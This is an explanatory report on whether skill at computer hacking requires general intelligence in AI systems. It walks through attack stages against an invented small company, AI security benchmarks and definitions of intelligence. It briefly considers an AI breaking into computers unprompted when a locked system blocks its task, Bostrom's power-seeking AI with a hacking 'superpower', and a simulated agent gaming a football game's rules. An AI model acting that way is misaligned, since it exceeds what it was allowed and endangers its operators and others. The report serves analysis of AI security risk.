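# Does skill at hacking require general intelligence in an AI system?

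## The question and the terms it uses

In computer security, hacking means getting a computer system to do something its owner did not permit. People do it to steal, spy or sabotage, and many companies pay specialists to hack their systems and report what they find. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do parts of this work. Two questions come up about how the skill relates to general intelligence, which for now means the ability to learn and plan across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Could a system built only for security work be expert at it but useless at nearly everything else? And would a general-purpose system break into computers when doing so would help it?

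If an AI system can hack expertly with few other abilities, a dangerous hacking system could appear well before general AI, perhaps as a small program that many people can run, and anyone who watched only the broadest systems would miss it. If expert hacking requires general intelligence, it cannot appear before general AI does. Whether general AI could exist without hacking skill is a separate question, because hacking might not require general intelligence and still come along with it. In that case, a developer who wanted a broadly able system that could not hack would have to remove the skill afterwards or control who can use it.

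The second question is whether an AI system breaks into computers only when someone tells it to. Such a system is a tool, and whether it is good or bad depends on who uses it. One that breaks in unprompted, because a locked computer is blocking its task, also endangers its own operator.

### The steps of an attack

An attacker wants the customer records of Fennel & Rowe, an invented company whose fourteen employees sell garden tools through a website. The website runs on shop software from an outside vendor, and the records are on a file server in the office. A technician, Marta, looks after all of it two days a week.

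The attacker first has to choose where to look, a step called reconnaissance. Fennel & Rowe has more exposed to the internet than its owners remember: the shop, the staff email, and a page for suppliers that nobody has opened in two years. Only some of this is useful to the attacker. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, describes a scheme for scoring the difficulty of simulated attacks. At the bottom of its reconnaissance scale, the attacker is given the target's address. Near the top, some leads are false, and the attacker often cannot tell what information matters until they find it.

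The next step is finding a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone make the system do what its owner did not permit. The supplier page might accept a kind of entry that its programmer never expected, or whoever set up the file server might have left it open to every machine in the office. Official definitions cover both cases and more. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. The *Vulnerability* page of CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of flaws, includes any conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This breadth matters for AI because a program that only reads the vendor's code might find the flaw in the supplier page but will not find the open file server, which is specific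 to one office's setup.

NIST's *zero day attack* entry defines the term as an attack on a previously unknown vulnerability. The "zero" has come to stand for the number of days the vendor has had to repair it. TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* page calls the flaw an "n-day" once it has been published. If Marta has not yet installed the vendor's repair for an n-day, the attacker can look the flaw up instead of searching for one. Either kind of flaw can let the attacker into the same system, but discovering a zero-day is a very different feat from looking up an n-day.

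Then the attacker has to confirm that the flaw is real. Suspected flaws are easy to find, but many are harmless because another part of the program blocks the dangerous entry. A careful attacker installs a private copy of the shop software and tries the attack there, where Marta cannot see it.

An attacker who has confirmed a vulnerability still needs an exploit, which is an input or program that makes use of it. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, treats finding a weakness and developing an exploit for it as distinct abilities, both of which an attacker needs. The gap between them can be large. Fennel & Rowe loses an afternoon if an entry crashes the supplier page, but it can lose the business if an entry lets the attacker run any command on the machine. Skill at exploits also helps with confirming flaws, since a working exploit is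 about the best evidence that a flaw is real.

The attacker now controls the web server, but the customer records are somewhere else. To move through the network, the attacker looks around from the captured machine, finds a password in an old file, discovers that it no longer works, and tries another way. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* contrasts well-bounded puzzles with open-ended environments. Far more than a puzzle does, an open-ended environment requires the attacker to maintain a plan over what may be thousands of actions, remember the layout of the network and what has already failed, and recognise when an approach won't work.

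Finally, the attacker has to deal with people. The attacker might telephone the bookkeeper and pretend to be from the courier firm's accounts department, which is social engineering, or might need to copy the records slowly enough that Marta's monitoring does not raise an alert, which is part of operational security. Unlike software, which behaves the same from one day to the next, Marta might get suspicious overnight and change the passwords.

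Real attacks do not keep strictly to this order. An attacker can start with a convincing email to the bookkeeper and skip the search for a software flaw. The defence company Lockheed Martin's well-known Cyberattack Chain lists seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, apply it to AI systems and look for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find seriously difficult. They judge a stage's difficulty by the time, labour and expertise it takes and by how hard it is to repeat at scale. On that view, an AI system that makes one stage much easier may change little if the main difficulty was in a different stage. An end-to-end attack is the whole chain, from choosing a target to reaching the goal,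 with no human supplying a step.

### How a language model gets its skills

Most of the AI systems in dispute are language models, programs that take in text and produce text. Their abilities come from deep learning rather than from instructions written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, describes deep learning as training a model to learn from examples. The model is a network of simple connected units in many layers. Each connection has a strength, or weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake.

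Pretraining comes first and uses most of the text. The model receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments, and the training procedure then changes the weights to make the actual next fragment more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of writing produces a model that can continue almost any kind of text. The writing includes novels and court rulings, but also program code, web server manuals and published accounts of old computer break-ins, so the model picks up some knowledge of security even if nobody set out to teach it.

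Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen collection of data, such as questions with good answers or analyses of known vulnerabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a procedure scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a way to recognise a correct solution but not the solution itself, so it suits tasks that a program can check. Security has many such tasks, because a program can test whether an exploit works. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from training after the initial stage and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from increasing model size.

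A system "built only for security work" is not necessarily narrow. A narrow system, in the strict sense, can do one kind of task and cannot learn others unaided. Fuzzing tools, which try large numbers of inputs on a program to see which ones make it fail, fit that description. A security-specialised model does not, even if its makers sell it only for security work. It is a general language model with further training on security material, and it still has what it learned in pretraining.

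### Agents and scaffolds

A language model only produces text, so it cannot act on Fennel & Rowe's website by itself. To do that, it has to run as an agent, which is a language model in a loop where it chooses actions, uses tools and sees the results. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), which presents a set of security exercises for AI systems, divides each turn of the loop into three parts. The model reads its memory and writes a response containing a command (act). The surrounding program runs the command on a real machine and collects the output (execute). The program then adds the response and the output to the memory (update), and the next turn begins.

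The scaffold is the human-written program around the model. It selects the model's inputs, gives it tools and checks its outputs, and small choices in it can matter a good deal. The agent that Zhang and colleagues built keeps only the original instructions and the last three turns in memory, so a password that appears in turn two is gone by turn six unless the model has copied it into its notes. They also tried other scaffolds, including one with web search and one with a fuller terminal.

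The scaffold makes it hard to tell how much of a result to credit to the model's intelligence. Suppose one programmer writes a scaffold that splits up the shop software, gives the model one page of code at a time to check for flaws, and tests each reported flaw on a private copy. A second programmer gives a model the website's address and an instruction to get the customer records. Both might find a real vulnerability, but in the first case the programmer had already decided where to look, how to check and what to do next, which left the model to make a long series of small judgements.

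### How researchers measure security skill

The easiest tests to run are questions and answers about security, which measure only knowledge. Rodriguez and colleagues also list uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves a person's performance. These studies are more informative about misuse than about what the system could do alone.

The most common test has been the capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the player retrieves a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately flawed system. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about building test networks at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) explains that the task is attractive because a program can grade it by checking whether the string matches. Human competitions also provide a measure of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues rate each of their 40 tasks by how long the first human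 team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They also divide tasks into subtasks so that an agent can earn partial credit.

These exercises leave out most of what happens after the attacker gets into Fennel & Rowe's web server. Ghanem describes the typical task as running on one operating system, in a small network where every machine can reach every other, with few false trails and no one monitoring. Players publish their solutions, which can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Capture-the-flag tasks are also meant to be solvable. Zhang and colleagues attach a working solution to each of theirs to ensure this, whereas a real attacker may spend a month on software with no usable flaw.

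Other tests skip the search for vulnerabilities and examine only exploit-writing. In CyberGym, one of the tests that Epoch AI describes, the model gets a description of a historical vulnerability and has to make the program crash. The crash counts only if it does not also occur in the repaired version, which checks that the model used the right flaw. The test does not measure whether the model could have found the flaw without the description.

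A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent can attempt an attack of many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model from Anthropic, describes a range that simulates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The number of steps adds to the difficulty, because an agent that got each step right 90% of the time, with no retries, would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time.

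Even so, AISI warns that its ranges are easier than real networks, because they have no active defenders or defensive tools and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off an alert. RAND, the US research organisation, calls for tests with active defenders for this reason in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Ghanem's ranges, as of early 2025, also assumed that the attacker already had a foothold, so they left out Marta and the telephone call to the bookkeeper.

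Scores also depend on how attempts are counted. Some give the average success rate of single attempts, while others credit a task if any one of several attempts succeeds. Epoch AI describes one case that allows sixteen attempts. The second method suits an attacker working on a private copy of some software, where failures cost only money. It suits an attack on a live office network less well, because each failure gives defenders a chance to notice.

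The last measure uses flaws that nobody planted. Researchers count the vulnerabilities that a system found in real software and that someone then confirmed, often through the public register of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI points out that the count may jump because spending on the search jumped, and that entries reach the register some time after the discovery. Researchers also can't calculate what share of the flaws the system found, because nobody knows how many it missed.

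Irregular's SOLVE+ goes furthest in separating the skills. It scores vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering at every step of an operation, and adds planning once for the operation as a whole. The scores within a step combine as

$$\text{step score} = \ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{c_i} - (n-1)\right)$$

where $c_i$ is the difficulty of the step in each of the $n = 5$ skills, usually between 0 and 10. The exponentials let the hardest skill dominate: a step that rates 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for staying hidden comes out at 3.2. Planning can add at most two points to the total. These weights are one commercial evaluator's judgement, and another evaluator might well give planning more.

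Irregular also left ordinary software engineering off the list, reasoning that it is a general skill that other tests already cover, but attackers still need it. "Hacking" therefore includes several tasks, some much closer to general ability than others. Spotting the bad entry form in Fennel & Rowe's shop software and getting the customer records out of the office while Marta is watching may require very different amounts of general intelligence, so the answer to this report's question may not be the same for both.

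## What general intelligence means and what "requires" means

Whether either of those jobs requires general intelligence depends partly on what "general intelligence" and "requires" mean. Intelligence has no agreed definition. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recalls that two dozen prominent psychologists gave somewhat different definitions in 1986, and AI researchers have since added their own. Three meanings matter here, because an expert hacking system could have a lot of intelligence in one sense and very little in another. "Requires" is also ambiguous, so people who seem to disagree about it may be making compatible claims.

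### Learning and planning across domains

AI researchers often use "general intelligence" to mean the ability to learn about many domains without special preparation for each, and to make plans that run across several of them. Humans have more of this ability than other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams largely by instinct, while humans can learn to do both, and can also learn to captain ships and prove theorems. Chimpanzees learn far fewer kinds of things than humans, whose brains are only about three times as large.

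The planning is easy to overlook. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, chooses among legal moves. It cannot phone its opponent at night to disrupt his sleep and make him play worse the next day, because it has no way to learn about telephones or sleep. An attacker at Fennel & Rowe also has options beyond the supplier page. A program that only generates entries for that page cannot discover them. A general system could learn that the company has a bookkeeper, that bookkeepers take calls from courier firms, and that a call might be quicker.

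General intelligence in this sense is not the same as human-level intelligence. A system could in theory learn across many domains and still be worse than most people in all of them. If hacking requires general intelligence, it might require only a weak form.

Chollet, then at Google, separates intelligence from skill. He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some scope of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tests differed from the training. Suppose two people get the same mark in a web security exam, one after ten years in the trade and the other after a month with a textbook. They are equally skilled, but the second learned faster and so is more intelligent by his definition.

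His reason for not measuring skill alone is that developers can buy it. They can write their own knowledge into a program, as the builders of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did, or they can supply enormous amounts of training data. Either way, the program may get better at its task without getting any better at learning. For a system that has to reach a sufficient level of skill at each task, his formula (with the symbols slightly simplified) is

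$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{D_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value the measurer places on it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. $P_T$ is the share of the solution the system already had at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information it received in training. $D_{T,C}$ is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that neither the starting system nor the simplest program for the training examples supplies. These shares come from comparing the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the job.

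If two systems reach the same skill on a task with equal generalisation difficulty $D$, but one needed half as much prior knowledge and experience, the task adds twice as much to that system's score. If the behaviour that worked in training works unchanged in the test, $D$ is zero and the task adds nothing. A program that learned to attack one version of the shop software and then attacks the same version has therefore shown skill but no intelligence.

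Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation. A system with local generalisation handles new cases of a known task, such as the same kind of flaw in another vendor's shop software. A system with broad generalisation handles situations its makers could not foresee, but only within one area of activity, as a car that could drive itself anywhere would. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new kinds of task. Hacking unfamiliar networks seems to need more than local generalisation, but not obviously more than broad generalisation. An expert hacking system might therefore be flexible within security but very poor at unrelated tasks.

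To put his definition into practice, he designed a set of grid puzzles meant to be easy for humans and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of general AI, warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. It also notes that the definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals. A very efficient learner might never act unprompted, so a high score would not show whether the system would break into computers on its own initiative.

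### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine and make no reference to humans. They compared definitions from psychologists and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent, for them, is anything that receives observations and rewards from its surroundings and responds with actions, so a dog qualifies and so does a chess program. Their formula is

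$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

$\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. The sum runs over every environment $\mu$ in $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, so it measures how well the agent does there. $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string almost always has a high complexity.

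The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights environments by simplicity. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts 1/1,024 as much. The weights have to be unequal, because nobody can spread equal weights over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10. The rule $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

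Specialized systems score badly on this measure. Deep Blue plays chess superbly, but chess is only one environment, and not an especially simple one. An agent that only keeps a table of its past actions and the rewards that followed would score higher, because it could learn simple patterns in many environments where Deep Blue would learn none.

A specialist hacking system would score no better. The shortest description of an office network, with its operating systems and shop software, surely runs to millions of bits, so perfect performance there would add less than $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ to the score, and complete failure would lose less than that. In practice, a system that did well in most simple environments and many complex ones would probably learn to operate in a computer network too, but a high score does not guarantee it.

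Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. A more serious problem is that the length of a description depends on the language used, technically called the reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that, for any environment, someone can choose a reference machine that makes performance in that environment alone determine an agent's score to within an arbitrarily small margin. If the language gave Fennel & Rowe's network an extremely short description, skill at hacking that network would determine nearly all of an agent's intelligence score. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines and expect the choice among them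 to make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent systems, but they concede that the problem has no elegant solution yet.

### The general factor

Psychologists often mean something else by general intelligence. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. He proposed that a single general factor, now known as *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. A factor is an unobserved quantity that statisticians infer from the correlations between scores.

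A correlation lies between −1 and 1, and the further it is from zero, the better one score predicts the other. In Spearman's data, students' marks in French and English had a correlation of 0.67. The share of variance that two sets of marks have in common is the square of their correlation, so the French and English marks shared about 45% of their variance ($0.67^2 \approx 0.45$), not 67%.

Suppose the French marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that guessing the average for every student would typically be wrong by about 10 points. Using the English marks to predict the French ones would reduce the typical error to about 7.4 points, since $10\sqrt{1 - 0.45} \approx 7.4$. The general factor predicted the French marks better than the English marks did, with a correlation of 0.88, and accounted for about 77% of the variance.

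A general factor describes how the members of a group differ. It does not measure the abilities that all humans share and chimpanzees lack. If every student became equally good at learning, the factor would disappear from the data, even though nobody had become less able. What a factor represents also depends on the group. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that factors extracted from language models' scores are often just proxies for model size.

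High scores are also less informative about machines than about people. Legg and Hutter observe that a computer might get a respectable IQ by using separate programs for number sequences, verbal analogies and similar tasks, yet be nearly useless at anything else. If "general intelligence" means the general factor, the question about hacking is the statistical question of whether, within some group of systems, those with high scores on other tests also have high scores on security tests.

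### General with respect to what?

No system is general without qualification. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in their no-free-lunch theorems that any two search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program accepts only four inputs, each of which may or may not crash it. That gives $2^4 = 16$ possible programs. A tester with two tries will find a crash in 12 of the 16, whichever two inputs they choose. Using the first result to pick the second input does not help, because across all 16 programs, whether one input causes a crash is unrelated to whether the others do.

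Real programs are a small, highly patterned subset of possible programs. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes in similar places, so an experienced tester finds more crashes than one who tests at random. But that experience amounts to an assumption about what programmers do, and it would be a handicap if programmers had the opposite habits.

Chollet concludes that "general" always needs a scope, and he proposes the range of tasks that humans do. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so a set of fitness tests would have a general factor of its own, but even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but one of the simplest possible rules is better than they are at finding the longest route.

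Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to universal intelligence, because their measure does not weight all environments equally. They are right, but their measure favors simple environments, which is also a choice of scope. Human tasks are a more useful scope for hacking, since a target such as Fennel & Rowe consists of things people built and the people who use them. In the rest of this report, "general intelligence" without a qualifier means the ability to learn and plan across many kinds of human task, including unfamiliar ones.

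Even a system with a great deal of general intelligence could not do everything. A hash function turns any piece of text into a short string of fixed length. The string is easy to calculate from the text, but if the function is secure, nobody can recover the text from the string except by guessing. Suppose Marta picks a long random password and the server stores only its hash. A tiny program with that password written into it can "reverse" the hash immediately. A far more intelligent system could not work out the password from the hash alone, because there are more possible passwords than any computer that fits in the universe could try. It might still get the password by reading the tiny program or by tricking Marta into revealing it.

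### Four meanings of "requires"

Someone who claims that expert hacking requires general intelligence could mean any of these:

| Meaning | What the person is claiming | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity in principle | No possible system could be an expert hacker without general intelligence. | A single possible narrow expert, however expensive |
| Necessity in practice | Even if narrow experts are possible, nobody can afford to build one. | A narrow expert built on a realistic budget |
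| By-product | Training a system to be generally able also makes it good at hacking. | A generally able system that hacks badly, although nobody suppressed the skill |
| Co-occurrence | Among existing systems, the generally able ones are also the good hackers. | Many existing systems that are strong in one respect and weak in the other |

If hacking requires general intelligence in principle, it also requires it in practice, but the reverse doesn't follow. The by-product claim is that general ability leads to hacking skill. This could be true even if there were easier ways to produce good hackers, just as cycling to work makes people fit although plenty of fit people don't own a bicycle. The claim's plausibility depends on how many underlying problems hacking shares with other work, which could be nearly all of them or very few.

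Only the necessity claims can reassure someone who fears a small, dedicated hacking program, while the by-product claim matters more to developers of general systems.

Co-occurrence is the weakest of the four. The companies that spend most on general ability may also spend most on security training, so the two could occur together even if neither helped the other. The pattern may also break as soon as somebody builds a new kind of system. Every strong chess player could also hold a conversation until people built strong chess computers, which could not.

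In the 1970s, according to Chollet, many people thought that chess required the whole range of rational thought. Allen Newell, a psychologist and computing pioneer, listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities it involved. Human players do use these abilities, but Deep Blue beat the world's best player, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching through possible moves, and its methods were of little use for anything except similar games.

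Chollet explains the mistake using chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have been able to learn it, and could have learned many other things in the same way. It is therefore reasonable to infer general ability from a human's skill, but not from the skill of a machine that acquired it another way. For the same reason, the fact that every expert human hacker has general intelligence is poor evidence that an expert machine would need it.

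Chess does not settle whether hacking requires general intelligence, however. Legg and Hutter note that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A hacker faces something like a change of rules with each unfamiliar piece of software.

### A lookup table of attacks

A thought experiment is enough to test whether hacking requires general intelligence in principle. Suppose a table lists software versions with known flaws and, for each one, an attack that somebody has already written and tested. A short program identifies the software on a target, finds it in the table and launches the attack. If the table includes Fennel & Rowe's version of the shop software and Marta has not installed the vendor's repair, the program gets in, even though it cannot learn or plan.

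The people who wrote the attacks in the table needed general intelligence, but the program that uses them does not. Chollet considers a similar case, a chatbot whose programmer has specified an answer to every possible query. He argues that such a program only records the result of its author's thinking, and is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone has written a proof. The claim that hacking requires general intelligence in principle is therefore false for known targets.

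Extending the table to unknown targets is much harder. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a table large enough to look up every reply needed in a conversation. A hacking version would store the right next move for anything a target might send. Suppose the target sends only 1,024 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of text. Each byte has 8 bits, so covering every possible input takes $2^{8 \times 1{,}024} = 2^{8192}$ entries. That number has 2,467 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

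The table would still be too large if it left out nonsense inputs. Legg and Hutter report that people can use their knowledge of language and the world to compress English to about 1 bit per character. On that estimate, if the inputs were ordinary English, there would be roughly $2^{1024}$ plausible inputs, a number with 309 digits. Attacks also take many steps, and if the right move depends on two such inputs, the exponent doubles.

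Legg and Hutter would count a lookup table as highly intelligent if it succeeded in a wide enough range of environments, because their definition does not depend on how an agent works inside or how efficient it is. A table that could only hack would still score low, as Deep Blue would. On Chollet's definition, even the all-purpose table would have no intelligence, because its makers would have supplied the whole solution in advance. A finite table of any size is logically possible, so in principle hacking does not require general intelligence, even against unknown targets, although no such table will ever be used to hack anyone.

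A table of realistic size can cover more targets if it does not require exact matches. Chollet describes one that responds to each new input as it would to the most similar stored one. He argues that even this crude method could master any task for which developers can generate unlimited training data, such as a video game. Such a hacking table might succeed against a shop that differed slightly from its stored examples but would probably fail on software that resembled none of them.

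The question is therefore whether a narrow system can break into targets it has not seen before, on a budget that an attacker might actually have. To handle new targets, a narrow system needs more stored examples, more rules from human experts or more searching, all of which cost money. Failed attempts on a live network also risk alerting Marta. An intelligence agency might be able to pay for a narrow system that a small criminal group could not afford, so general intelligence can be necessary in practice for the group but not for the agency. Cheaper computing might later put the narrow system within the group's reach, and general intelligence would then no longer be necessary for either.

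## The argument that expert hacking needs general intelligence

A narrow system that could break into unfamiliar targets might cost more than anyone could pay. The philosopher Nick Bostrom came close to claiming this in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. Chapter 6 lists six tasks that would matter to an AI system trying to gain power: making itself more intelligent, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and doing profitable work. Bostrom says a system has a "superpower" if it is good enough at one of these tasks.

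To have what Bostrom calls the hacking superpower, a system needs skill well above that of other agents, such as computer security experts. He sets a higher standard for self-improvement, technology research and profitable work, where the system must substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, applies the higher standard to all six superpowers. Bostrom's text gives that reading some support, because he adds that at most one agent can have a particular superpower at any time.

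Bostrom then remarks that creating a machine with any one of the superpowers "appears to be an AI-complete problem". A system could solve an AI-complete problem only if it could also solve every other problem that humans can. But he says it is unclear whether a system could have some of the superpowers for long without the rest, and he can imagine a specialised engineering system that is brilliant at technology but has no other skills. He gives no reasons specific to hacking. His remark also concerns systems that outclass the world's security experts, so a narrow system that only matched one of those experts would not contradict it.

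### Could hacking be AI-complete?

Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a label for a class of hard mathematical problems. Mathematicians have shown how to convert any NP-complete problem into any other, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has proved anything comparable for AI-complete problems, so calling a problem AI-complete expresses a belief about how hard it is.

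One can imagine such a conversion for hacking. Suppose Fennel & Rowe put its customer records behind a page that opens only for someone who correctly translates a new poem. If the page had no security flaws, a system would have to translate poetry to get in. The page could test any other human skill instead, so a system that could break into every possible target of this kind would need every human skill.

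But no expert can break into every possible target. A sensible attacker would ignore the poem and look for a mistake in the program that grades the translation, or try the file server instead. Hacking is AI-complete if it means getting past any possible barrier, but nobody holds human experts to such a high standard.

### The argument in steps

The claim that hacking requires general intelligence in practice has better prospects. Bostrom does not set out an argument for it, but this one would support his remark:

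1. Targets are open-ended. The next one may have software, machines and staff unlike any the attacker has met.
2. To break into such a target, the attacker has to model it, which means working out how the software behaves, how the organisation works and what its people will do.
3. Only a system that can learn about many kinds of thing can build those models at a price anyone would pay.

If all of this is true, nobody will build an expert hacking system without building a generally intelligent one.

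Bostrom's doubts about his imagined engineering system support the argument. He suggests it might need abilities outside engineering to understand what its users wanted, predict how a design would behave in real use, deal with unexpected faults and get materials. A hacking system would have similar needs. Someone who asks for Fennel & Rowe's customer records probably does not want a backup from seven years ago, but a system that knew only about software would have no reason to guess that.

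The range of security work also supports the argument. In *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) treat superhuman security skill as specific to one domain, but that domain is very broad. It includes reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code), exploit-writing, code-breaking, forensics and hardware. They want a system to apply each of these to office networks, industrial equipment, robots, phones and other connected devices. That makes 25 combinations of discipline and setting, each with its own tools and ways of going wrong.

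However, few human experts cover all 25, and a system need not either. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors report results for a language-model agent on 54 capture-the-flag tasks. The agent took 9 minutes in total on the reverse-engineering tasks, compared with nearly five days for people, but more than twice as long as people on the code-breaking tasks. Mayoral-Vilches and many of his co-authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes AI models for security, and these figures are for the company's own product. Even so, such uneven results suggest that a system could be an expert in one security skill and weak in another.

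### Easier targets

The first weakness in the argument is that attackers can often choose their targets. Suppose a narrow tool works against 1 in 500 online shops. It will almost certainly fail against any particular shop, but an attacker who runs it against 10,000 shops can expect to get into about 20. If any shop's records will do, the attacker never has to understand an unfamiliar target.

An attacker hired by a competitor to get Fennel & Rowe's records does not have this option, and needs another way in if the tool fails. A commenter on the 2014 forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* makes the point about AI systems in general, saying that a narrow system's one approach has to work, while a general system can search through many. The premise that targets are open-ended is therefore much stronger for attacks on a chosen victim than for attacks on whoever happens to be vulnerable.

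The argument also needs "open-ended" to mean that new targets differ in kind, as they would if each had some rules of its own. A very large number of targets would not be enough, as Go illustrates. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are at most $3^{361}$ arrangements, a number with 173 digits. Most games soon reach a position that nobody has seen before, but AlphaGo can handle it because the rules stay the same. If unfamiliar software were like an unfamiliar Go position, a narrow system could learn to attack it.

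### Hacking as an exchange of strings

Cho (2026), in *What is the AGI in Offensive Security?*, argues that digital targets all have the same form underneath. He models a target as a state machine, a system that is always in some state and moves to another according to definite rules:

$$g : S \times \Sigma^{*} \to S \times O^{*}$$

$S$ is the set of states, $\Sigma^{*}$ is the set of possible input strings and $O^{*}$ is the set of possible output strings. Given the current state and an input, $g$ determines the next state and the reply. A login page waits for a name, then waits for a password, then either lets the user in or goes back to waiting. The hacker is a policy,

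$$\pi : (O^{*})^{*} \to \Sigma^{*}$$

which takes the replies so far and produces the next input. One very crude policy ignores most of the replies and works through a list of common passwords until the page lets it in.

Cho shows that a long string with markers between the messages can record the whole exchange. Another string can record the policy, because anything a computer can carry out has a finite description. Since language models take in and produce strings, he concludes that one could, in principle, approximate the policy of any successful hacker.

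The fact that a task such as hacking involves only strings does not show how much intelligence it takes. A string can also record a chess game, a court ruling or a doctor's conversation with a patient. Knowing that the answer is a string also does not help anyone find it, just as knowing that a safe's combination is a string does not help anyone open the safe.

Cho also argues only that there exists some setting of a model's weights that would imitate a given policy, if the model were large enough and had enough data. The impossibly large lookup table exists in the same sense. Cho does not show that training would find those weights, and he says that his argument does not imply that current models can attack autonomously. A computable policy can also be useless, such as one that tries every possible long password.

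The formalism is more useful for identifying abilities a hacker does not need. If everything that passes between attacker and target is a string, a system can attack software without eyes, hands, or the ability to find its way around a room. But Cho leaves human thinking out of his model, so it does not cover attacks that deceive people, such as the telephone call to the bookkeeper.

### Rules and feedback

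Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, offers a more useful test of when a machine could hack a target without understanding it broadly. In *When AIs Start Hacking* (2021), he argues that an AI system needs three things before it can invent a hack: rules in a form that a computer can process, a goal, and feedback on how well it is doing. By "hack" he means any use of a system's rules that defeats their purpose, including a tax loophole.

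Simulated games provide all three, and quite simple systems have found hacks in them. In a football simulation, one system learned to kick the ball out of play so that the goalkeeper had to throw it back in, leaving the goal undefended. The system did not need to know what football was or how people would react to the tactic.

Ordinary software also provides much of this. Its code defines its rules precisely, and a crash is clear feedback. A program can therefore look for inputs that crash Fennel & Rowe's supplier page without knowing what a supplier is. If hacking involved only finding such inputs, the premise that attackers must model unfamiliar organisations and people would be false.

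No precise rules describe how an office and its staff behave. An attacker can't look up what would make a bookkeeper suspicious, and one who guesses wrong may not get another chance to apply the lesson. Schneier expected this ambiguity to protect most non-digital systems for a while, but he made exceptions for tax codes and financial systems, which he considered formal enough for an AI system to search for loopholes.

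Some software flaws are difficult for the same reason. Suppose the shop shows every customer's orders to anyone with an account. Nothing crashes, and the code does what its programmer wrote. This is a flaw only because customers expect their orders to be private, and a system would have to know that to recognise the flaw. Marta could write the expectation down as a rule for a program to check, but she would have to do the same for every other expectation that people have about shops. She would need to write far fewer rules for a system with general knowledge.

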